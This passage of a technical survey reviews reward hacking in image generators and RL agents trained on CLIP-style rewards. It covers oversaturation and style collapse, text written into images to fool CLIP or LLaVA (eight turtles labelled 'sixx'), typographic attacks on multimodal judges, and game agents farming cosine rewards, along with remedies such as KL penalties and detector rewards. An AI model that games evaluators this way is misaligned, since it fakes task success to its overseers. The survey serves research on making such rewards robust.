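| HPS and artifact reward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |

The smaller model started with much lower grades, so a reward for attractive pictures could still improve it in several ways. The larger model had less room to improve, and its consistency and realism both declined.

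*DanceGRPO* shows the same contrast between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX. The last column gives the overall score on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

| Generator and reward | HPS | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| … trained on HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
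| … trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX, original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| … trained on HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| … trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS alone raised Stable Diffusion's GenEval score by 0.10 and lowered FLUX's by about as much. The FLUX run is a case of reward hacking, because the reward rose while the model got worse at following prompts. FLUX's images also took on an unnatural, "oily" look, which *DanceGRPO* illustrates with the prompt "A photo of cup".

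Adding a plain CLIP score to the reward fixed both problems. GenEval rose to 0.687, above the original FLUX, and the pictures looked more natural, but the gain in HPS shrank by a little over 40%. Although CLIP is weak with grammar, it evidently still supplied what HPS lacked, which was mostly sensitivity to the prompt. *DanceGRPO* reports only overall GenEval results for these runs, so it is unclear whether counting, colours or positions improved.

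Ba, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that existing rewards help generators that often fail to match the prompt and harm those that already match it well. Choosing the best of several pictures by CLIPScore likewise helped older generators more than newer ones. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few generators that differ in much more than quality.

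### Plain CLIP as the only reward

Some studies used a plain CLIP score as the only reward and reported a separate score for each part of GenEval. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Show-o, which fills in the pieces of a picture over many rounds, starting with its most confident predictions. In *SimpleAR*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a generator that produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Ba and colleagues instead applied the direct-gradient method of Clark and colleagues to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

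| Generator | Reward | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colour of each object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | None | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Show-o | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SimpleAR, 0.5B | None | 0.73 | – | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| SimpleAR, 0.5B | HPS v2 | 0.81 | – | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| SimpleAR, 0.5B | CLIP | 0.82 | – | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
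| SimpleAR, 1.5B | None | 0.87 | – | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| SimpleAR, 1.5B | HPS v2 | 0.94 | – | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| SimpleAR, 1.5B | CLIP | 0.90 | – | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | None | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | HPS v2 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | PickScore | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | CLIP | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

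Show-o improved on every property, including those that CLIP handles badly in tests. Its pictures also became statistically closer to real photographs from COCO (the usual distance measure, FID, fell from 9.24 to 8.32), so the gain on GenEval did not come with obvious damage to the pictures. However, the improvement would be small if measured from the scores that Wang and colleagues list for Show-o, 0.68 overall and 0.31 for position, perhaps because they refer to another version of the model.

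As with selection by CLIPScore, part of the improvement in the position score may come from fewer missing objects. In Show-o, the share of pictures with both objects rose from 0.52 to 0.90. If the objects had been correctly placed in the same fraction of those pictures as before, the position score would have risen from 0.11 to about 0.19. It reached 0.35, so training seems to have improved the arrangement too.

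The same calculation for the two SimpleAR models predicts 0.25 and 0.28, and they reached 0.26 and 0.28. The extra objects explain nearly all of the gain in these models, as they would if CLIP scores did not depend on position. The estimate is rough because the position and two-object tests use different prompts, but it shows why a higher position score is weak evidence that the reward distinguishes left from right.

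Colours improved by more than the extra objects can explain. The calculation predicts 0.26 and 0.34 for SimpleAR, but the CLIP-trained models reached 0.38 and 0.45. This may be consistent with the tests in which CLIP confuses swapped colours. A generator asked for a red apple and a green cup may well make both objects red, so that "green" fits nothing in the picture. A score based only on which words apply can penalise that mistake but would miss an exact swap. GenEval's totals do not separate the two kinds of error.

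HPS v2 is a fine-tuned version of the CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used, so their comparison of the two nearly isolates the effect of the human choices. Plain CLIP gave better results on position and colour at both sizes, although the differences in position were only 0.02 or 0.03. Wang and colleagues also found that GenEval scores rose with the reward during training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gains in counting to the fact that GRPO compares pictures made for the same prompt, so CLIP only has to rank them correctly more often than not. To test this, they generated ten pictures with the right number of objects and scored each against three prompts, which gave the right number, half that number and twice that number. The prompt with the right number scored highest for all ten pictures. But telling four giraffes from two or eight is much easier than telling four from five. The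 test also compares three texts for one picture, whereas GRPO compares several pictures for one text, and CLIP can be better at one than the other.

When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on plain CLIP, its success rate fell from 99% to 38% even on prompts for a single object. This fits the suspicion that following the score's gradients directly produces meaningless patterns that raise the score, as it did when programs adjusted single pictures. However, Ba and colleagues call the run a crash and do not report its final CLIP score, so readers cannot tell whether the generator hacked the reward or training broke down. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, also from 2025, reports that training on plain CLIP brought only limited improvement, but no reward hacking.

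The PickScore run is easier to interpret because the average reward rose from 22.03 to 22.72 while the score for giving each object the correct colour fell from 0.55 to 0.48. Ba and colleagues also describe distorted styles and tones in the images.

A Stanford student project trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CLIPScore as the reward, and separately with a variant that subtracts the image's average score against slightly altered prompts. Neither trained model clearly beat the original on T2I-CompBench++, which the students attribute partly to CLIP's weakness with spatial relations. But the rewards barely changed during the single pass of training, so the generator had hardly learned to raise either score.

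None of these runs shows a generator learning wrong counts or positions because CLIP scores them higher. The evidence is consistent with a reward that is useful for objects and colours, somewhat useful for counting, and nearly insensitive to position.

### Richly detailed pictures

According to Ba and colleagues, scores based on CLIP and on BLIP, a related image-text model, mark down pictures that contain more than the prompt mentions. Their argument divides the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v; t), and the rest, I(v | t). They then treat the CLIP score as roughly

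I(v; t) / √( I(t) × [I(v; t) + I(v | t)] )

Extra detail raises I(v | t), which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls. This is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't compute these quantities. The additive account of CLIP's vectors leads to the same prediction more directly. If a prompt names two objects, its cosine similarity is 1 with a picture of only those two and √(2/8) = 0.5 with a picture that also shows six others.

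Ba and colleagues tested the claim by using a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generating pictures from both sets with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

| Score | Pictures from short prompts | Pictures from detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
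| Aesthetic score | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The penalty is clear for CLIP and the two scores built on BLIP, but tiny for HPS and PickScore. PickScore fell by 0.022, while training on PickScore raised it by almost 0.7. Fine-tuning on human choices has apparently offset most of CLIP's penalty. Another test compared the detailed picture with one that people had chosen from an older collection. HPS scored the detailed picture higher in 72% of cases and PickScore in 75%, against 53% for CLIP.

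A lower score for added detail can be correct, since someone who asks for a plain white cup may not want a crowded kitchen behind it. Ba and colleagues treat the detailed picture as the better one when they label their data, so the size of the error depends on that assumption. *DRM* (2026) makes a related criticism, that CLIP's training favours what a picture contains over how it presents it.

The proposed remedy changes the target. Ba and colleagues retrained CLIP to predict

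min( CLIP(picture, prompt) / θ, 1 )

for ordinary pictures and exactly 1 for the detailed ones. Once the similarity reaches the threshold θ, a closer match earns nothing more, so the generator has no reason to strip away detail. A second score, called HP, grades the look of the picture without seeing the prompt. In a study with ten people and 300 prompts, pictures from the generator trained on HP won 71% of comparisons with the original generator, and those trained on the capped score won 56%. The remedy is aimed at one weakness. It does not teach CLIP to recognise swapped colours or reversed positions.

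### Staying close to the original model

The most common general safeguard subtracts a penalty for moving away from the generator that training started with. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, use the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For their type of generator it reduces to a weighted squared distance between the two models' predictions at each denoising step:

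penalty = β × wₜ × ‖v_trained − v_original‖²

Here v is the model's prediction of how to change the noisy picture, wₜ depends on the step and the amount of noise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A change survives training only if it increases the reward by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty does not depend on what the change does, so it is the same for correcting a wrong position as for an equally large shift towards glaring colours.

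Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. The two rewards were GenEval's detector-based check and PickScore. DeQA, in the table, is a model that grades technical image quality.

| Reward | KL penalty | Reward reached | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval check | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
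| GenEval check | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the GenEval check, the penalty prevented a large loss of quality without lowering the reward. It lengthened training, however, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reported a similar result with another kind of generator, which reached 0.93 on GenEval with or without the penalty but scored better on most other measures with it.

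When PickScore was the reward, training without the penalty made the pictures converge on a single style, and different random starts led to almost identical results. The quality scores did not reveal this loss of variety. Like CLIP, PickScore does not reward variety, and neither do the aesthetic score, DeQA or ImageReward. Training with the penalty preserved variety. *DanceGRPO*, which omits the penalty, also shows pictures from different starts becoming alike after training.

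This may be one reason why studies disagree about PickScore. *GRPO-Guard* (2026) calls reward hacking with PickScore relatively minor, based on a combined measure of image quality that includes HPS v2. A generator that always draws the same attractive picture could score well on that measure. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), by contrast, reports that training on PickScore tends to sacrifice image quality.

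The penalty can also limit useful learning. When Luo and colleagues added it to their CLIP-trained Show-o, the model scored 0.62 on GenEval instead of 0.73. They suggest that the penalty harms smaller models more, but they did not compare model sizes, and a weaker penalty might have lowered the score less. Without the penalty, training became more sensitive to the learning rate. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter generator on four rewards, including plain CLIP. In that work, a moderate penalty reduced early hacking of the secondary rewards and improved the main reward.

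Two newer variants are more selective. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of GRPO, describe GARDO, which applies the restraint mainly where the reward model is uncertain, because generators often find inflated scores there. They also describe DDRL, which keeps the generator close to real pictures instead of to its own earlier self. Its loss is

L = L_RL + α × KL(real pictures ‖ generator)

The second term becomes large if the generator gives real pictures a very low probability, so it should also discourage a collapse into one style. None of these penalties corrects the reward. If a score ranks "on" above "under" for every mug, training still pushes the generator in the wrong direction, but not as far.

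### When to stop

Early stopping limits the distance by ending the run before the damage outweighs the gains. It adds no computation, but it needs an outside measure to show when to stop, because the reward may keep rising as the images get worse. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPS v2 score was still rising when the images became heavily oversaturated around step 160. Hong and colleagues' HPS run began to collapse only after 1,200 steps, so a safe stopping point for one generator is a poor guide for another.

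The outside measure must also respond to the fault in question. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the aesthetic score was rising too, so it would have given them reason to continue. The signal was clearer when Zhou and colleagues optimised ImageReward for image editing. At the highest reward strength, ImageReward was barely higher than at more moderate settings, while HPS v2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score all fell as the optimisation continued.

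Stopping training early also cuts off useful learning. Liu and colleagues report that with a suitable KL penalty, Flow-GRPO matched the high reward of a run without the penalty and kept its image quality. They conclude that the penalty is not just another form of early stopping.

### Tiny gaps between scores

*Pref-GRPO* attributes the early collapse under HPS v2 to GRPO exaggerating tiny differences in score. HPS v2 gave the images in a group more similar scores than UnifiedReward, a multimodal judge, did, and the run with HPS v2 showed reward hacking sooner.

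Several methods smooth the reward to reduce this effect. *AR-GRPO* (2025) rounds the CLIP and HPS v2 scores to 0.5, 1 or 1.5, so pictures with slightly different scores usually get the same reward. If a whole group gets the same rounded scores, CLIP and HPS contribute nothing to the update. During training, the HPS reward rose and the CLIP reward stayed about level. The curves do not show how much hacking the rounding prevented, and the rounding may also have removed much of the useful signal in the CLIP score.

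Rounding also creates new edges. If eleven of the twelve pictures in a group get a value of 1 and one just crosses the edge to 1.5, GRPO's division gives that picture a training value of +3.3 and the others −0.3 each. A negligible difference in the original score thus becomes a very strong training signal. Rounding therefore helps only when most groups do not have scores on both sides of an edge.

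*Pref-GRPO* replaces the separate scores with comparisons between pairs of pictures in a group. Each picture's reward depends on how often it wins, which spreads the rewards more widely before the division. The method's pictures kept the original style of FLUX and did not deteriorate during long training. However, it requires more judging, since a group of twelve contains 66 pairs. If the judge picks the wrong picture in a pair, the method still reinforces it.

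Luo and colleagues used a simpler method. They discarded any group of images whose score spread was in the lowest tenth of those seen so far, and generated new images to replace it. Show-o scored 0.73 on GenEval with this filter and 0.60 without it. The filter requires generating extra images, but it avoids comparisons in which CLIP scores barely separate good images from bad ones. It does not help when CLIP scores a bad image well above a good one.

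### Adding rewards for what the first one misses

Combining rewards can address a specific weakness, provided that one of them measures the thing the others overlook. The scales need some care, because HPS values lie around 0.3 and PickScores around 22. *DanceGRPO* normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

Aᵢ = (r_HPS,ᵢ − mean_HPS) / sd_HPS + (r_CLIP,ᵢ − mean_CLIP) / sd_CLIP

where Aᵢ is the training value of picture i. A picture with glaring colours might get +1.2 for HPS and −1.0 for CLIP, which leaves only +0.2. Exploiting HPS pays less when it makes CLIP's score worse. The combination is still in use in 2026, for example in *AdaGRPO* (2026), which trains on HPS v3 and CLIP together.

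Combining rewards does not correct a flaw that none of them penalises. HPS and the detector both failed to penalise distorted bodies, so the distortions remained when the two were combined. Only the artifact reward reduced them. Adding PickScore to HPS should likewise do little for spatial relations. Neither CLIP nor PickScore improved positions when *Getting Space Right* (2026) used them to select pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each extra reward also takes computing time and adds a weight to choose.

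For counting and position, a program can check the picture directly. The GenEval reward in Flow-GRPO gives a picture with N_made objects, where the prompt asked for N, a value of

1 − |N_made − N| / N

A picture with three dogs instead of the requested four gets a reward of 0.75, and one with two dogs gets 0.5. For position, a picture gets part of the reward if it contains the right objects and the rest only if the detected boxes have the requested arrangement. With this reward, the score for counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95, for position from 0.24 to 0.99, and for the colour of each object from 0.52 to 0.86.

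Those figures come from the same kind of check that served as the reward, but the generator also improved on other tests. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different prompts and another detector, its position score rose from 0.285 to 0.545. The generator was trained only on prompts for two to four objects, but the share of images in which it drew five or six correctly rose from 13% to 48%. SimpleAR's position score rose by at most 0.04 with plain CLIP as the reward. The generators and training sets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows how much a generator can learn about position from a reward that measures it.

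Detectors work only for prompts that a program can turn into a checklist. To cover freer descriptions, *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward model on 80,000 pairs of pictures that people had verified for spatial accuracy. *SpatialReward* (2026) splits the prompt into separate requirements, checks them with specialised programs, and uses a multimodal model to reason about the results. Both papers report better spatial accuracy than with existing rewards. The first method needs more data than a cosine between two vectors, and the second needs more computing time. Like every reward in this section, both cover only the faults that someone thought to measure.

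## Images that contain the words of the prompt

CLIP's image encoder responds to a written word much as it responds to the thing the word names. An image generator trained on a CLIP score might therefore raise its reward by writing "turtle" in the picture instead of drawing a turtle. A *typographic attack* adds misleading text to a picture to change a model's output.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues demonstrated attacks that use written words, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. They found a single unit in CLIP's image encoder that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to waste containers and the words "trash" and "garbage". They then put handwritten labels on everyday objects. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a note saying "iPod" in front of it,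 an example The Decoder reported at the time.

In a larger test, Goh and colleagues used a program that printed text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With "trash", 95.4% were classified as waste containers, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. The text did not have to name the object. "Meow" led to the label "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases, and "$$$" led to "piggy bank" in 36.4%. These rates come from classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, not from the cosine similarity between picture and text.

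The apple picture contains the word "iPod", and a classifier limited to one label cannot report both the apple and the word. A similarity reward has the same limit because it gives one number for the whole picture, so written words and drawn objects count towards the same total.

### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Radford and colleagues noticed early in CLIP's development that it was learning to read text in images, and this ability improved over the project. It worked best on digitally printed words and less well on handwriting and street numbers. CLIP probably learned to read because web captions often repeat what is written in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. Contrastive training favours anything that helps to pick out the right caption, and matching the letters is often enough.

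*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often captions in LAION-2B repeat words that appear in their images. A text-recognition program found writing in 54.6% of almost two billion images, and about 61% of those had captions that repeated at least one of the words exactly. Over the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches.

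LAION may contain more images that repeat words from their captions than the web in general, because it includes only image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 under OpenAI's CLIP. In CC12M, which was filtered by rules instead of CLIP, 37% of the images contained text and 6% of caption words appeared in the image.

Lin and colleagues also erased writing from LAION pictures, filled the gaps from the surroundings, and scored the results with CLIP ViT-B/32. Erasing the words that the caption repeated lowered the average cosine from 0.336 to 0.299. Erasing areas where other pictures had text lowered it only to 0.334, so most of the drop came from losing the words. The difference of 0.035 between the two erasures corresponds to 0.087 in CLIPScore, about as much as Riise and colleagues gained by choosing the best of 390 pictures.

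This test is close to training a generator on the score, since it compares two pictures against the same text. It shows that written words that match the text raise a picture's score, but it doesn't show that a picture with only the word would score higher than one with only the object.

To test the cause, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different parts of LAION. Models trained only on pictures with writing were the best at matching printed words, but poor at recognising objects. With 12 million pairs, one such model reached 12.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while the same network trained on pictures without writing reached 37.0%.

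A CLIP model trained on 100 million pairs chosen to exclude visible text had an average cosine of 0.163 between an image of a printed word and the same word as text, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Changing the data can therefore make a contrastively trained model respond much less to writing in images. The model's ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 52.6% against 63.3%, but it had only a quarter as much training data.

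### Newer encoders

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested 99 contrastive models on 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". A model was right if it gave the photograph a higher cosine similarity with the object's name than with the word on the note. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the word covered.

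They gave multimodal models the same two options as a multiple-choice question. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG-14 trained on LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
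| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's original models were much more vulnerable than the others, whatever their size. Filtering training data with OpenAI's CLIP also seems to give the new model the same weakness. A ViT-B/16 trained on one large web collection scored 88.7% with the word visible, but only 71.2% when CLIP had selected the training pairs.

All the LLaVA versions in the test use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 image encoder, but the version with the largest language model did far better than the smaller ones. In a preliminary experiment, giving LLaVA a more robust encoder did not clearly improve its performance, so the encoder alone does not determine how a multimodal judge behaves.

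Recent defenses identify the parts of the encoder that carry written words and suppress them without retraining. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this for CLIP, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change also helps multimodal models answer questions about pictures with misleading text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 46.9% under attack, with a loss of at most 1% on ordinary pictures. These papers test classification and question answering, not encoders used as rewards.

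### Eight turtles and the word "sixx"

The clearest training case comes from Black and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts of the form "n animals". The reward did not come from a contrastive score. It came from LLaVA, in three steps:

1. The generator makes a picture for a prompt such as "six turtles".
2. LLaVA receives the picture and a general question, for example "what is happening in this image?", and produces a short description.
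3. A program compares the description with the prompt using BERTScore recall, and the result is the reward.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. If p₁ to pₘ are the vectors of the prompt and dⱼ those of the description, all of length one, then recall is

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (pᵢ · dⱼ)

The reward function matches each word of the prompt with the most similar word of the description and averages the similarities. A description that mentions six turtles scores high whether LLaVA counted the turtles or read the number written in the image.

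In the published example, the trained generator produced eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them. On their project page, Black and colleagues say that such text fooled LLaVA. A policy gradient reinforces only what the generator has already sampled, so some earlier pictures must have contained shapes a little like letters. This is plausible because Stable Diffusion learned from LAION pictures, many of which contain writing.

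Black and colleagues presented only one picture as evidence and did not count how often the generator wrote numbers. They also did not erase the text and ask LLaVA again, so LLaVA might have described eight turtles as six even without the writing. That explains the whole case poorly, though, because a misspelt "six" appeared during training. They did not test a remedy, and for their other examples they picked by hand the last version of the model before its pictures deteriorated.

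The writing reached LLaVA's language model through features learned by CLIP's image encoder. But LLaVA could then include the written number in its description, whereas CLIPScore produces no description. The run therefore shows that a generator can learn to raise a reward by writing text in an image, but not that CLIPScore would have rewarded the same picture.

A generator rewarded with CLIP similarity might learn to write the prompt's words in its images, because matching text raises the score. CLIP also counts poorly, so the word "six" could raise the score more than drawing six turtles. However, Show-o drew the right number of objects more often after Luo and colleagues trained it with plain CLIP as the reward. An object detector counted the objects and gave no credit for written numbers, so writing them cannot explain the improvement.

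### Figures with scrambled labels

In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) used a plain contrastive score to compare models that turn a caption into a program in TikZ, a language for drawing scientific figures. AutomaTikZ v2 is a language model that writes the program from the words of the caption. The TikZero model first converts the caption into a substitute for an image encoder's output, and the part that writes the program receives only this substitute.

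AutomaTikZ v2 had a much higher CLIPScore, and Belouadi and colleagues suspected that it was copying more of the caption into its figures. They checked this as follows:

1. Each model produces a figure for each of 1,000 captions, and a program computes the figure's CLIPScore.
2. The program replaces every letter of the visible text with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that "loss" becomes "ybff". The rest of the figure stays the same.
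3. It scores the altered figure against the original caption.
4. It divides the new score by the old one. A low ratio means that much of the score depended on readable text.

The scores below are multiplied by 100. They use SigLIP's encoders instead of CLIP's, so they are not comparable with the CLIPScores of other studies. The two versions of TikZero differ in their training loss.

| Model | Original text | Scrambled text | Share kept |
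|---|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero, squared-error loss | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |
| TikZero, cosine loss | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |

Before scrambling, AutomaTikZ v2 led both versions of TikZero by more than five points. Afterward, it was slightly behind one and 0.8 points ahead of the other. Human raters also saw only a small difference. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a figure matched its caption, AutomaTikZ v2 averaged −0.18 and the cosine version of TikZero averaged −0.25.

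Copying words from a caption is often correct, since a figure about training loss should probably have an axis labelled "loss". When the text in the figures was scrambled, those made by people kept only 50.8% of their score, almost the same as those of AutomaTikZ v2. GPT-4o's figures kept even less, yet they still had the highest score after scrambling, and the raters preferred them. A low percentage therefore shows how much of a score comes from text, but not whether the text belongs in the figure. Scrambling may also lower the score by adding nonsense that does not fit the caption, as well as by removing words that do.

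Nobody trained these models to raise CLIPScore. AutomaTikZ v2 learned to reproduce programs that people had written, and TikZero learned to imitate an image encoder's output and to turn pictures into programs. The copying came from the models' design and training data. The comparison therefore shows that CLIPScore can reward copying, but not that a policy would learn to copy to raise its score.

### The missing training run

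No published study seems to have trained an image generator on a plain contrastive score and erased the text from the pictures it made before and after training. Black and colleagues trained a policy with a reward based on LLaVA's descriptions, while Belouadi and colleagues used a contrastive score only to evaluate finished models. The missing experiment matters because CLIP is still one of the most widely used rewards for image generators, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*.

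The closest experiments raise CLIP's cosine similarity with the prompt for one picture at a time. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) adjusted the position and colour of a set of curves by gradient ascent. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" contained letters resembling "Yeti", and the one for "Hashtag" repeated the word many times. *CLIPDraw* scored several distorted copies of each drawing. Similar averaging removed hidden pixel patterns in *FuseDream*, but it does not remove words, which usually stay legible when a picture is shifted or cropped. Subtracting 0.3 times the similarity to "Words and text" from the score reduced the writing in the "Hashtag" drawing, but such penalties often had little effect on other drawings.

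In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) used CLIP to steer the image generator VQGAN, and pictures for words such as "peas" and "police" contained letters from those words. They then trained a matrix that removes most spelling information from CLIP's vectors. With the matrix, the share of printed English words that CLIP matched with the right text fell from 76% to 1%. Its accuracy on photographs with a misleading word rose from 33% to 41%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 57% to 50%.

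When Materzyńska and colleagues steered the same generator with the altered vectors, the pictures still showed the right things but contained much less writing. They measured the writing with a text-detection program on 1,000 pictures for real words and 1,000 for nonsense strings. The writing therefore depended on CLIP's ability to recognize written words. But the generator's weights never changed, so the experiment does not show whether training would make the generator routinely add writing.

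A training run could answer this with the controls that Lin and colleagues used. For the same prompts before and after training, one would erase all visible text from each picture, and separately erase an equal area elsewhere. The contribution of the text is then

D = (average score with other areas erased) − (average score with text erased)

If D rises during training, text in the images accounts for part of the increase in reward. The prompts should not ask for any text, and counting the requested objects separately would show whether the words replaced them or appeared beside them.

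## Agents rewarded for matching an instruction

CLIP scores a caption or an image once, when it is finished. When the policy controls a game character or a simulated robot, it usually receives a score at every step. An instruction such as "climb down the ladder" replaces the prompt, and the frames on the screen replace the picture. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the basic version, in which the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current frame and the instruction.

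Researchers usually call such a policy an agent. It learns to maximize its total reward over a whole run, so it can gain by finishing the task or by staying where the score is fairly high. Unlike most captioning studies, these experiments often have an exact measure of success that is separate from the similarity score, because the simulator records whether the agent completed the task.

### Three games with written walkthroughs

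Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested such rewards in three games:

- Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which the instructions lead towards mining a diamond.
- Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of ladders, ropes and keys, for which they wrote 97 instructions.
- Minigrid's "Go to seq" task requires the agent to touch at least three objects in a given order, in nine rooms drawn with simple shapes.

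The games reward only the final goal, so the agent needed the cosine rewards for guidance along the way. In the existing methods, the agent gets one instruction at a time, and the program moves on to the next once the cosine rewards for the current one add up to 2.0. An agent can therefore get past an instruction by collecting many partial scores without ever carrying it out.

Of the two reward models, Pixl2R compares only the latest frame with the instruction, while ELLM- uses several recent frames. For the encoder, Huang and colleagues tried CLIP and X-CLIP, which was trained on videos instead of still pictures. They fine-tuned both on recordings of expert play because the games look nothing like photographs, and dropped X-CLIP when it did no better than CLIP. The agent results therefore apply to a fine-tuned CLIP, not the original.

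They then took recordings that matched their instructions and spoiled the match in four ways. They negated the instruction ("do not …"), played the recording backwards, swapped the order of two joined tasks in either the recording or the text, or removed one of the two tasks from either the recording or the text. The spoiled pairs kept high scores. The result for negation agrees with NegBench, and a model that sees one frame cannot check the order of events. Some of the pairs with a task removed arguably still match, because a recording of two tasks fulfils an instruction that names only the first. But the fine-tuning had already included similar spoiled pairs as wrong examples, so this kind of training did not remove the weakness.

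### What the trained agents did

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents chose the easiest actions that earned reward, such as walking in one direction, and neglected moves that need exact timing. They collected rewards across much of the map, even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the reward model also often failed to reward agents that had reached the goal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the abstract drawings.

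The table compares these agents with others that had either no added reward or a reward called DEIR for seeing something new. The score combines the success rates on each instruction so that consistent progress counts more than one lucky run.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Cosine, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
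| Cosine, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Cosine, latest frame, and exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Cosine, several frames, and exploration | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The cosine reward on its own did worse than no added reward in all three games, though the differences in Montezuma were tiny. In Minigrid, adding the cosine reward to the exploration reward cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9. The Crafter results are harder to interpret because the fixed list of instructions was itself a handicap. For example, it did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

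This happened even though the fine-tuned CLIP had a precision of 98% on test recordings from Crafter, so only 2% of the recordings it accepted were wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because the F1 scores in the same table do not fit the precision and recall. Agents in training reach situations that expert recordings do not contain.

### Why rewarding failure does more harm than missing success

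To separate this kind of error from CLIP's other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the cosine similarity with simulated rewards based on the agent's true position in Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents below also received an exploration reward.

| Simulated reward for following instructions | Learning speed (area under the reward curve) | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
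| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small false rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent with no instruction reward, like one whose reward misses every success, loses guidance but can still explore, whereas a false reward encourages it to go to the wrong place. When agents were rewarded regardless of the order in which they followed the instructions, they kept pursuing the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it.

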